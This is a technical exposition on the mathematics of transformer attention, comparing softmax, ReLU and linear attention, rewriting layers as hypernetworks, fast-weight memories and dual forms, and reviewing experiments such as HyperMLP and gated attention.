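The boundary for the second position, $x_2 = -\phi(x_1)\,x_1$, is curved. It passes through the origin, $(2, -1.76)$ and $(-2, 0.24)$, while a straight line through the first two points would reach $(-2, 1.76)$. The output has a kink all along this curve. With a fixed context, an ordinary ReLU head has kinks only along a finite number of hyperplanes, so it can't reproduce the function exactly. The proof doesn't show how closely many flat boundaries could approximate the curve, or whether any language task needs the curve.

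Linear attention has no activation function and therefore no boundaries. For the scores 1, −1 and 2 in the worked example, the output is

$$1\cdot(0,1) - 1\cdot(1,0) + 2\cdot(-1,1) = (-3, 3)$$

The linear head subtracts the row for the second position, which the ReLU head ignored. It leaves out a position only if that position's score is exactly zero. Lu and Yang conclude that linear attention has no selection step because every input uses the whole context, which acts as a single matrix generated from the text when there is no normalisation.

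By the same criterion, softmax has no selection step either, but it can make the unwanted weights much smaller compared with the wanted one.

### Building a neuron from a head

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves a converse, that a head whose queries, keys and values each have a single entry can implement one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. The unit must use the activation function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, also called Swish, or a rescaled version of it.

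The construction adds a bias token, an extra position with no information about the text, and lets each ordinary token attend only to itself and the bias token. Let $z = x \cdot w^{\text{in}}$ be the unit's score. The head gives the current token a score of $0$ and the bias token a score of $-z$, so softmax gives the current token the weight

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The value is $z$ at the current token and $0$ at the bias token, so the weighted sum is $z/(1+e^{-z})$. The output matrix multiplies this by $w^{\text{out}}$, which gives exactly $\text{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{in}})\,w^{\text{out}}$. For a score of 3, the current token gets a weight of 0.95 and the head writes 2.86 times $w^{\text{out}}$.

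Rescaled versions of SiLU come within about 0.02 of GELU, another common activation function, and can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. The restricted mask is less natural, but Huben and Morris show that a head can approximate it with its weights if every position has its own marker in the stream. A context of 1,024 tokens then needs 1,024 extra entries, and the head must add very large numbers to some scores, which would interfere with training.

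The construction also needs many heads, one for every hidden unit. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer and would need another 49,152, though each would have an internal size of 1 instead of 128.

The theorem does not cover the SwiGLU units used in most current models. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output. A softmax head returns a weighted average of values, so its output cannot exceed the largest value, and doubling the input only doubles the values. So no fixed number of softmax heads acting on the same stream can match a SwiGLU unit on all inputs. Normalisation keeps a trained model's inputs within a limited range, where softmax heads can still approximate the unit.

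Huben and Morris suggest using the conversion to apply methods developed for attention-only models to feed-forward layers. But each new head contains only the original vectors of the unit it replaces, $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$, in a different arrangement. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, so does the head that replaces it.

### How precisely each layer retrieves

The noise-to-signal ratios given earlier for ReLU and the exponential follow from a short derivation. Zhong and colleagues treat heads and feed-forward layers as associative memories, which return a stored value when given its key. If the query equals a stored key $k_i$, the memory returns

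$$\kappa(k_i, k_i)\,v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \kappa(k_j, k_i)\,v_j$$

The kernel $\kappa$ turns the match between two vectors into a weight. The first term is the signal and the sum is the noise. The derivation assumes that all entries of the keys and values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Zhong and colleagues measure noise by its average squared length, divided by the squared length of the signal. The values are independent and average zero, so the products of different values cancel on average and only the squares remain. For a large number $N$ of pairs, this gives

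$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \approx N\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(k_j,k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i,k_i)^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random keys $k_j$.

The dot product of a random key with itself is about $d_h$, the number of entries. Its dot product with another random key has mean 0 and variance about $d_h$. A linear kernel therefore gives unwanted keys an average squared weight of $d_h$ and the right key a squared weight of $d_h^2$. ReLU sets half of the unwanted weights to zero, which halves their average square. The exponential kernel first divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d_h}$. For an unwanted key, this gives a standard normal variable $Z$, so the squared weight is $e^{2Z}$, which has an average of $e^2$.

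| Kernel | Average squared weight of an unwanted key | Squared weight of the right key | Noise to signal | With $N = 8{,}192$, $d_h = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d_h$ | $d_h^2$ | $N/d_h$ | 64 |
| ReLU | $d_h/2$ | $d_h^2$ | $N/2d_h$ | 32 |
| Exponential | $e^2$ | $e^{2\sqrt{d_h}}$ | $N/e^{2(\sqrt{d_h}-1)}$ | 0.000009 |

The ratios compare squared lengths, so a ratio of 32 means the noise vector is about 5.7 times as long as the signal. The exponential figure is only a rough guide, because the squared length of a random key with 128 entries typically varies by about 16 in either direction, enough to change the ratio by a factor of 13.

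Besides using a different kernel, feed-forward layers have longer keys than attention heads, because their input vectors span the whole stream. With the original transformer's 2,048 hidden units and 512 stream entries, the ReLU formula gives a ratio of 2, much lower than the 32 for a ReLU head with a long context.

Zhong and colleagues propose that each layer's kernel is as precise as its task requires. Attention often has to find one particular token, so it benefits from a precise kernel. A feed-forward layer has to fit what the model learned in training into a fixed number of units, and a less precise kernel may let unrelated facts share a key. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Anthropic gave feed-forward layers an activation function called SoLU, whose kernel is the linear one multiplied by the exponential. Single units responded to fewer unrelated things, but the model did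 worse on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions. This fits the proposal, but changing the activation function can affect training in other ways.

The formulas depend heavily on the keys being random. For example, 128 perpendicular keys of equal length and their negatives make 256 keys. If the query equals one of them, the other scores are zero or negative, so a ReLU memory returns the right value with no noise. For 256 random keys, the formula predicts as much noise as signal.

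Training could also make keys more alike than random ones. Suppose every unwanted key has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the query and is otherwise random. For 8,192 keys of 128 entries, the exponential kernel's ratio rises from 0.000009 to about 0.45, and the ReLU ratio rises from 32 to about 2,100. The exponential kernel is still far more precise, but its retrieval is no longer close to noiseless.

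The ReLU result also depends on where the cutoff lies. With random keys, the right key scores about 128, while the unwanted scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 11. Subtracting 64 from every score before applying ReLU removes nearly all the unwanted keys and halves the signal. The noise-to-signal ratio then falls from 32 to about a ten-millionth, below that of the exponential kernel. Most of the imprecision the formula gives for ReLU therefore comes from placing the cutoff at zero, and a model with a suitable bias term could learn a higher one.

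## Other exact rewritings of the same layer

The two-layer form that Lu and Yang derive has one hidden unit for each position in each head. A whole attention layer also has other exact forms, and their units are different. Write $a^h_{t,i}$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$ when the current token is at position $t$, and $B_h = W_V^h W_O^h$ for the head's OV circuit. The layer adds to the stream

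$$o_t = \sum_{h}\,\sum_{i \le t} a^h_{t,i}\; x_i B_h$$

We can add these terms in any order. Take the three positions of the earlier worked example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and two heads. Head 1 swaps the coordinates and gives the positions weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Head 2 copies the coordinates and gives the positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

| Position | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total |
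|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (−0.7, 0.7) |
| Total | (−0.6, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.1, 1.4) |

Each column adds up to the output of one head, which is a two-layer network, and each row adds up to everything the layer takes from one position. Only the total of the whole table, $(-0.1, 1.4)$, enters the residual stream. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, summing over positions or heads discards which terms made up the sum, so later layers respond identically to any two tables with the same total.

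### One matrix for each pair of positions

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, sum over the heads first:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} x_i \Big(\sum_{h} a^h_{t,i}\, B_h\Big)$$

The bracket is a single matrix, and each pair of a current token and an attended position has its own. In the example, the layer multiplies position 1 by

$$0.2\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + 0.5\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

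A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Here its input is the list of attention weights that the heads give to one position, which is $(0.2, 0.5)$ for position 1. Schug and colleagues call this list a latent code, though "head code" is more specific. In a layer with 32 heads, each head code has 32 numbers, and every matrix the layer generates is a mixture of the same 32 OV circuits.

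Errors such as "keep … in bay" come from the fixed output rows of a single head. Two heads together can avoid them. If one attends to "keep" mainly from "in" and the other mainly from "at", the mixture of their OV circuits depends on the current token.

Because positions compete under softmax, a head code also depends on tokens other than the two it connects.

Schug and colleagues propose that head codes help transformers solve new combinations of familiar subtasks, because all pairs of positions use the same OV circuits. They trained small models from scratch on two kinds of problem. In the first, the model is given examples of an unknown logical function and has to apply it to a new input. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. "And" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts from 1. Each function joins several terms with "or". Every term occurs in training, but some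 combinations do not.

The other problem, SRAVEN, is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each panel of a three-by-three grid holds four integers from 0 to 7, and four rules from a set of eight determine how they change along the rows. The model receives eight panels and must predict all four integers in the ninth. The order of the integers differs between columns, so the model must also identify which ones belong together. Schug and colleagues held out a quarter of the rule combinations for testing.

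They then looked at the head code the final token uses to attend to itself. Given only this code, a simple classifier could predict which logical terms or SRAVEN rules applied, including in combinations absent from training. In SRAVEN, models with a single head, which therefore can't mix heads, did noticeably worse on new combinations.

Both findings could also be explained by heads that work separately. In a softmax head, the weight a token gives itself is one minus its total weight on the other positions, so the code also records how much each head attends elsewhere. A layer with one head can make only one selection at a time, which would hurt performance even if mixing OV circuits had no special role.

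### Strengthening the hypernetwork

If ordinary attention benefits from acting as a hypernetwork, a more powerful hypernetwork might do better. Schug and colleagues designed hypernetwork linear attention (HYLA) to test this:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \text{ReLU}\Big(x_i \sum_h a^h_{t,i} W_V^h\Big) \Big(\sum_h a^h_{t,i} W_O^h\Big)$$

HYLA gives each pair of positions a small two-layer network in place of a matrix, without adding trained parameters. The network's hidden units are the entries of a mixed value vector, not positions. HYLA also drops softmax and normalises the scores across heads instead of across positions.

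The table gives results on unseen combinations, with standard errors over three runs. For the logic task, Schug and colleagues withheld 70% of the combinations and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the answers that the model predicts. For SRAVEN, they trained four-layer models on 20 million problems.

| Attention layer | Logic, $R^2$ × 100 | SRAVEN, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63 ± 2 | 57 ± 1 |
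| Linear | 60 ± 5 | 56 ± 1 |
| HYLA | 81 ± 8 | 69 ± 2 |
| HYLA without ReLU | 85 ± 5 | 57 ± 0.2 |
| Linear, normalised across heads, with ReLU on each head's values | 57 ± 4 | 55 ± 0.3 |

HYLA's ReLU is necessary for its gain on SRAVEN but not for its gain on the logic task. The logic gain seems to come from weighting the output matrices as well as the value matrices, which pairs one head's value matrix with another head's output matrix, something ordinary attention never does. The last row shows that a ReLU inside each head doesn't help, so the SRAVEN gain depends on mixing heads before the ReLU. With enough data and large enough models, softmax and linear attention also solved about 80% of the unseen SRAVEN problems.

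Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, that the benefit depends on difficulty. They trained transformers on SRAVEN with each feed-forward layer divided into eight smaller networks, or experts, only some of which are active for a given token. On problems with two rules, HYLA did no better than softmax and sometimes did worse on unseen combinations. It did clearly better on problems with more rules, however many experts were active. This is roughly what one would expect if HYLA helps with composition, but its change of normalisation could also matter more on hard problems.

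For ordinary language modelling, Schug and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on 130 billion tokens. HYLA performed better than linear attention and nearly as well as softmax attention. These comparisons show that a model can benefit from composing operations across heads, but HYLA differs from a standard layer, which may not learn to compose in the same way.

The evidence from standard layers is divided. Schug and colleagues cite earlier work that removed all but one head from some layers of trained models with little loss of performance, and a layer with one head has no mixture to control. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into functional parts and finds that the interpretable parts of attention layers usually span several heads.

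### A matrix written by the context

Linear attention has another exact form, because without softmax a head can add up its whole context before the current token's query plays any part. Leaving out the scaling,

$$\text{head}(x_t; X) = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i W_O = q_t \Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i^{\top} v_i\Big) W_O = q_t M_t W_O$$

Each token adds the matrix $k_i^{\top} v_i$ to $M_t$, and the query then reads from the total. In the worked example with one head, we can take the context vectors as keys and the output rows as values. The matrix is then

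$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (1,-1)\,M = (-3, 3)$$

which is the output that linear attention gave before. Replacing the first two tokens, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ produces the same matrix. No later query to this head can distinguish the two contexts, although they have different tokens and would give different scores.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in 1991. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, continually changes the "fast" weights of another network according to the input. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent to these systems apart from normalisation. In a linear-attention head, $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the slow network and $M_t$ contains the fast weights.

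This form makes a capacity limit visible. To retrieve stored values without interference, the keys must be perpendicular to one another, and keys with 128 entries allow at most 128 perpendicular directions. Schlag and colleagues conclude that once the text is longer than that, retrieval may become unreliable. They therefore propose that the head first look up the value already stored under a new key, $\bar v_t = k_t M_{t-1}$, and then write only a correction:

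$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}(v_t - \bar v_t)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. If $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, looking up the key afterwards returns exactly $v_t$. We can still write this head as a sum over positions, but the row for each position now depends on the tokens before it, because they determine the correction.

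Softmax does not allow a finite matrix of this kind. The regrouping requires a weight that is the dot product of a vector computed from the query and a vector computed from the key, $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, note that a broad class of similarity functions can be written this way, but $\phi(q)$ and $\phi(k)$ may need infinitely many entries. The exponential in softmax needs infinitely many, so a softmax head has to store each token's key and value separately. If keys and values have 128 entries each, the head stores 256 numbers per token, while $M_t$ has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ numbers however long the text is. The matrix is therefore smaller for any text longer than 64 tokens.

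Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show that many recent alternatives to softmax attention are fast-weight systems with different rules for updating the matrix. The same trained linear-attention model can process one token at a time, storing only the matrix, or compute all the scores between positions in parallel, which is faster in training. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, but a researcher monitoring the computer would find scores only in the second case. Examining the hardware therefore can't settle whether to treat matrices or positions as the units.

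He and colleagues, whose reading of attention as a network with predicted weights came up earlier, tested a related design on images. Their model WeightFormer predicts the weights of ordinary layers from a summary of the image and has no explicit attention weights. In one version, the change to a layer's weights is

$$\Delta W = W_1 (X^{\top} X) W_2$$

An unnormalised linear-attention head has exactly this form if $W_1$ is its QK circuit and $W_2$ is its OV circuit. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, adding this $\Delta W$ to part of a small convolutional network raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.8%. A more complicated generator reached 76.4%. It also matches linear attention, with an activation function applied to the keys and values and some averaging over neighbouring parts of the image.

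The small version of WeightFormer reached 81.3% accuracy, against 79.8% for a comparable transformer, DeiT-S, with somewhat fewer parameters. It was nearly four times as fast on large images, so a fixed-size summary can work well for image classification. For these generators, though, multiplying the same matrices in a different order would recover the attention weights, so the results don't show that the weights are absent in any deeper sense.

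### Attention over the training data

The same algebra can turn a fixed weight matrix into attention. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result from the 1960s to the linear layers of modern networks. In plain gradient descent, each training input $x_n$ changes a layer's weights by $x_n^{\top} e_n$, where $e_n$ is the error signal at the layer's output, multiplied by the learning rate and with its sign reversed. Starting from weights $W_0$, the trained layer computes

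$$xW = x\Big(W_0 + \sum_n x_n^{\top} e_n\Big) = xW_0 + \sum_n (x \cdot x_n)\, e_n$$

The last sum is linear attention, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. The same rewriting applies to each linear map inside a transformer, including $W_Q$, $W_K$ and both matrices of a feed-forward layer. This simple form does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately.

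Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits and stored all 384,000 inputs that each linear layer received during training. For every test image, they added up the attention weights on the training images of each digit. Among the test images that the network classified correctly, the digit with the largest total was the correct one in 75% of cases at the first linear layer and 85% at the last. Individual weights indicated the answer less reliably than these totals. For one correctly classified 6, some training images of zeros had weights as high as those of any 6.

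In another experiment, they trained the network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, the digit examples are all still there, but the clothing examples also receive large weights and interfere. The network misread one clear "1" as a "3", and in the last layer the largest total weight was on dresses, which share the label 3. Masking the clothing examples in every layer would restore the original accuracy, because it would return the network to its weights from before the clothing training.

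Irie and colleagues note that a linear layer can be written as attention in many ways. The matrix $M$ above came from three key-value pairs, but two pairs are enough to produce it, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $(-1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$ respectively. Irie and colleagues' version links each term to a training example, but it requires storing the whole training history, so it can't be used to analyse a finished model whose developers did not record that history.

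### Why the algebra cannot choose the units

An exact rewriting can even move the effect of the text into a different layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing part of a prompt and changing the next feed-forward layer's weights can leave the output unchanged. In a simplified model without the residual connection, let $a$ be the attention layer's output without that part of the prompt and $a + \delta$ its output with it. The required change to the first feed-forward matrix is

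$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{a^{\top}(\delta W_1)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad a\,(W_1 + \Delta W_1) = (a + \delta)\,W_1$$

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a block like those in Google's Gemma models. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never performs this weight update, and that their equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including a model's random weights before training.

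The groupings by position and by head hold for random weights too, as does the context-written matrix in linear attention, so these formulas alone cannot be used to learn what training has produced. All these forms are correct, so the choice between them depends only on which units have stable roles: positions within a head, head codes, matrices written by the context, or training examples.

Interventions can provide evidence that algebra can't, but several explanations may still fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Different algorithms perfectly passed a strict causal test, which required that changing a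 step of the algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. An experiment is therefore most useful where two proposals predict different results.

If the working units are positions within heads, a researcher should be able to describe each head's role without knowing what the other heads are doing. Moving one head's attention from one position to another should then change the prediction as its OV circuit implies, across many states of the other heads.

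Head codes would be the better choice if the weights of different heads formed a limited number of recurring combinations, each with its own effect. In SRAVEN, for instance, one could copy a whole head code from a problem with one rule into a problem with another. If the hypernetwork account is right, the model should then apply the first problem's rule, and copying any single entry should have much less effect. In a softmax layer, the experimenter would have to rescale each head's other weights to keep its total at one.

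One could test whether a softmax head acts like a context-written matrix by fitting a matrix to its outputs for some queries in a text, then using that matrix to predict its outputs for other queries. Accurate predictions would mean that keeping the positions separate adds little for those queries. A matrix with 128 rows is unlikely to describe a head that precisely retrieves individual tokens from among thousands of distinct keys.

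Training examples are harder to test, because the dual form only gives the effect of subtracting an example's term from the finished weights. Retraining without that example would also change the error signals at later training steps. The most heavily weighted examples would be useful units if leaving them out of training changed the relevant prediction much more than leaving out the same number at random.

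## Training experiments that change the selection or the readout

Researchers can test whether a constraint of standard attention matters by removing it and training a new model. One constraint, visible in the two-layer form, is that each hidden unit has a fixed tie to one position. Lu and Yang designed HyperMLP to remove this constraint.

### Mixing positions

HyperMLP inserts a trained matrix into each layer of the head. Without its normalisation and gates, the head computes

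$$h = x_t W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top} R_1, \qquad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}(h)\, R_2^{\top} X\, W_V W_O$$

In standard attention, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are identity matrices. $R_1$ combines the scores of different positions, so one hidden unit can respond to several tokens. $R_2$ combines the rows that the units write, so a unit can match one position and write from its neighbour, which a standard head cannot do.

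In the worked example, the scores from newest to oldest were 2, −1 and 1. If $R_1$ adds the first score to the second, they become 2, 1 and 1. ReLU now selects the second unit, although that token's own score is still −1.

A full mixing matrix for 4,096 positions would have 16.8 million entries. HyperMLP instead uses a diagonal matrix plus a rank-16 matrix, and the current token sets the strength of each of the 16 components.

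The rows of $X$ must run from newest to oldest so that the entry that mixes the current token with the previous one stays in the same place as the context grows. If the oldest token came first, this entry would be in row 5 at the fifth token and row 500 at the five-hundredth, and the model would have to learn the same relation separately for every length.

HyperGLU, a variant of HyperMLP, gives each unit two scores. ReLU applied to the first determines whether the unit is active, and the second determines how strongly. Plain ReLU attention uses a single score for both.

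Mixing positions makes a head's hidden units harder to interpret. *Rethinking Sequence Modeling with HyperMLP* (Lu, 2026) describes entry $i$ of a standard head's scores as always meaning "match to token i". This is the only readable label a hidden unit has, and mixing removes it. A researcher could still look up which tokens feed into a unit, but the combination changes with the current token. Lu lists interpreting these learned units as future work.

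### The controlled study

Lu and Yang compared about 30 variants of attention. They used MAD, a set of six small diagnostic tasks such as recalling and copying tokens, and a language model with GPT-2's structure, trained for 40,000 steps on web text. Every model had two heads per layer, and most had the same parameter budget.

Softmax and ReLU attention performed about equally when used with rotary position encoding and a short convolution, which mixes each key and value with those just before it. Their MAD averages were 80.15 and 80.50, and their language-modelling losses were 3.0466 and 3.0481. Lu and Yang conclude that softmax is not essential. On individual tasks, however, softmax did better at memorising training data (86.8 against 79.2), and ReLU did better at fuzzy recall, where the match is inexact (61.3 against 51.1).

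Their main result is that mixing positions raised the MAD average of a ReLU model from 66.78 to 81.01. The model that scored 66.78 had no rotary encoding. The table adds a ReLU model with rotary encoding and the gains that Lu and Yang derive from their theory.

| Task | Predicted gain from mixing | ReLU, no rotary encoding | ReLU, rotary encoding | HyperMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | high | 36.5 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
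| Fuzzy recall | high | 32.6 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| Noisy recall | high | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Selective copying | medium to high | 73.9 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Exact recall | low | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Memorising training data | low | 57.7 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Average | | 66.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |

Four of the six predictions hold up reasonably well when HyperMLP is compared with the model without rotary encoding. The other two concern noisy recall, which could not improve because the baseline was already perfect, and memorisation, which improved by 17 points where the theory predicted little improvement. But adding rotary encoding alone brings a ReLU model to within half a point of HyperMLP, and Lu and Yang do not report the variation between training runs needed to judge whether that difference is meaningful.

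Much of the gain on MAD therefore probably comes from information about distance, which the mixing matrices also supply. Adding rotary encoding to HyperMLP lowered its average to 74.90, so the two do not simply complement each other. The importance of ordering also fits this explanation. In versions with a larger parameter budget, mixing with the newest-first order gave a MAD average of 81.8 and a loss of 3.05, while mixing without it gave an average of about 46.3 and a loss of 4.36. Plain ReLU attention with no mixing reached a loss of 3.26.

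HyperMLP has a clearer advantage in language modelling. Its loss was 2.9956, against 3.0481 for ReLU with rotary encoding and convolution, which lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 21.1 to 20.0. However, HyperMLP also has gates that rescale the entries of queries and values according to the current token. In the ReLU models without rotary encoding, adding the gates lowered the loss by 0.093, and then adding the mixing lowered it by 0.087. The study has no model with rotary encoding, convolution and gates but no mixing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the stronger baseline comes from mixing and how much from the gates.

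A model that mixed only the scores and left the readout tied to positions had a loss of 3.0001, so nearly all of the benefit for language modelling came from changing the selection. HyperGLU had the lowest loss among the models with equal budgets, at 2.9865, though its MAD average of 81.12 was almost the same as HyperMLP's.

### Shrinking one layer or the other

Lu and Yang advise shrinking the QK circuit before the OV circuit. Their own results fit this advice for softmax but not for ReLU. All six models below use convolution and no rotary encoding, and the figures are their losses.

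| Activation | Neither shrunk | Smaller QK | Smaller OV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0897 | 3.1042 | 3.1384 |
| ReLU | 3.1070 | 3.1762 | 3.1323 |

Shrinking QK worsened the ReLU model's result by 0.069, nearly five times as much as it worsened the softmax model's. We would expect this if softmax can make finer distinctions than ReLU can with a low-rank selection layer, as the rank-one case suggested, but a single run of each model is weak evidence.

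The result raises doubts about the design of HyperMLP, which uses ReLU and shrinks QK to a quarter or an eighth of the usual rank to make room for its mixing matrices. Mixing may change which layer can be shrunk with the least harm, but Lu and Yang did not report a HyperMLP model with a smaller OV circuit instead.

### Larger models and speed

Lu and Yang also trained language models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, and models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At each size, they ranked eight architectures on 16 benchmark measures and averaged each architecture's ranks, so the best possible average was 1.

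At the smaller size, HyperGLU had an average rank of 2.31, HyperMLP 2.97, ReLU attention with convolution 5.13 and softmax attention 5.28. At the larger size, HyperGLU averaged 1.88 and softmax 4.22. HyperGLU scored 36.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 28.0% for softmax. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, HyperGLU scored 53.1% and softmax 55.2%.

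Average ranks give small differences the same weight as large ones. Both models scored about 1% on the MATH benchmark and only slightly above chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so their order on these tests means little. The 1.3-billion-parameter comparison also leaves out ReLU attention and HyperMLP, so it supports HyperGLU as a whole but doesn't show which part of it helps at that size.

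The mixing is incompatible with FlashAttention, the fast implementation that softmax models commonly use. In a small model with texts of 1,024 tokens, a training step took 0.119 seconds with HyperGLU and 0.088 with FlashAttention. Lu and Yang acknowledge this and leave tests on very large models to future work.

### Gates before and after softmax

Gating experiments compare selection and readout more directly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. They multiplied the entries of different vectors inside attention by learned gates between 0 and 1.

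| Gated vector | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| Query | 201 | 5.981 |
| Key | 25 | 6.016 |
| Value | 25 | 5.820 |
| Head output, before $W_O$ | 201 | 5.761 |
| Layer output, after $W_O$ | 100 | 6.017 |

Gates on queries and keys, which affect selection, barely helped. Gates on values and head outputs helped much more with the same number of extra parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a gate between $W_V$ and $W_O$ prevents the two matrices from merging into a single low-rank linear map, and because the gates are often close to zero and so filter the head's output.

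The gain was smaller in a stricter test, where Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to offset the parameters added by the gates. With training on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130, though it also made training more stable.

These results leave open whether the readout was the bottleneck. A single gate for each head, which can weaken the head's output but not change its direction, reached a perplexity of 5.792 and gave 88% of the improvement from gating every entry. Multiplying a head's output by a number is the same as multiplying all its attention weights by that number, so one could equally call this gate a change to selection. The useful gates all act after softmax and before $W_O$, so they let a head write less than a full weighted average. Gates on queries and keys only change the scores, and the weights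 still sum to one.

The learned term in the softmax denominator of OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a similar effect. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a term is equivalent to a gate. If $a_i$ is the ordinary softmax weight, $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ and $b$ is the learned score, then

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z + e^b} = a_i\,\frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = a_i \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\log Z - b)$$

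For scores of 2, 0 and −1 and $b = 0$, the gate is 0.90. Lowering every score by 4 leaves the ordinary softmax weights unchanged but cuts the gate to 0.14, so the head can write little when nothing matches well. This gate depends only on the scores, unlike the gates of Qiu and colleagues.

Both changes reduce attention sinks. Gating head outputs lowered the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Softpick* (2025) compares other remedies by the share of heads that give the first token a weight above a threshold of 0.2. This share was 48% with softmax, 19% with the gpt-oss term and zero with Softpick, a modified softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) argues that Softpick fails at initialisation, when the model's weights are still random.

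### What replacing softmax can establish

*Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) describes a replacement for softmax that compares queries and keys along single dimensions so that sorting can speed up the computation. Softmax reached a lower loss than this method in models trained to fill in missing words. This result is consistent with the tie that Lu and Yang found, because sliced attention also restricts what the scores can express.

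Softmax attention can become unstable during training. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) tested sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, in models of single-cell biological data. In a stress test with long inputs and no limit on gradient size, the softmax model's training collapsed at around 55,000 steps. Its largest attention score in the first layer had grown from about 20 to 230 million. An otherwise identical sigmoid model trained stably for all 80,000 steps.

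A successful replacement shows that a model can learn the task without a certain constraint, but it doesn't show how an existing softmax model computes, because the replacement changes what training finds. Ran-Milo trained single-layer models on the trigger task described earlier. As the theorem predicts, the softmax model developed a sink, while the ReLU model reached comparable accuracy without one. An explanation of the softmax model based on the ReLU model would therefore miss the sink. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a more general effect, in which training itself drives softmax towards concentrated weights.

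### Architectures that expose selection or readout

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studied block attention residuals, which replace the fixed sum in the residual stream with a softmax-weighted average of earlier states. The softmax weights select among layers rather than positions, and a researcher can read from these weights how much each earlier state contributes.

Javadov first loaded an ordinary language model into this architecture with fixed weights. The current state received 84% of the weight on average, whatever the text contained. The selection weights were visible but had no learned content.

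In a model trained with this architecture from the start, the weights did vary, but they were a poor guide to how much each source mattered. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell on 200 simple retrieval problems. At the inputs to feed-forward layers, the current state had 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability by 1.25. The token embedding had only 23%, but removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38. The most recent completed block of layers had about 9%, and removing it made almost no difference.

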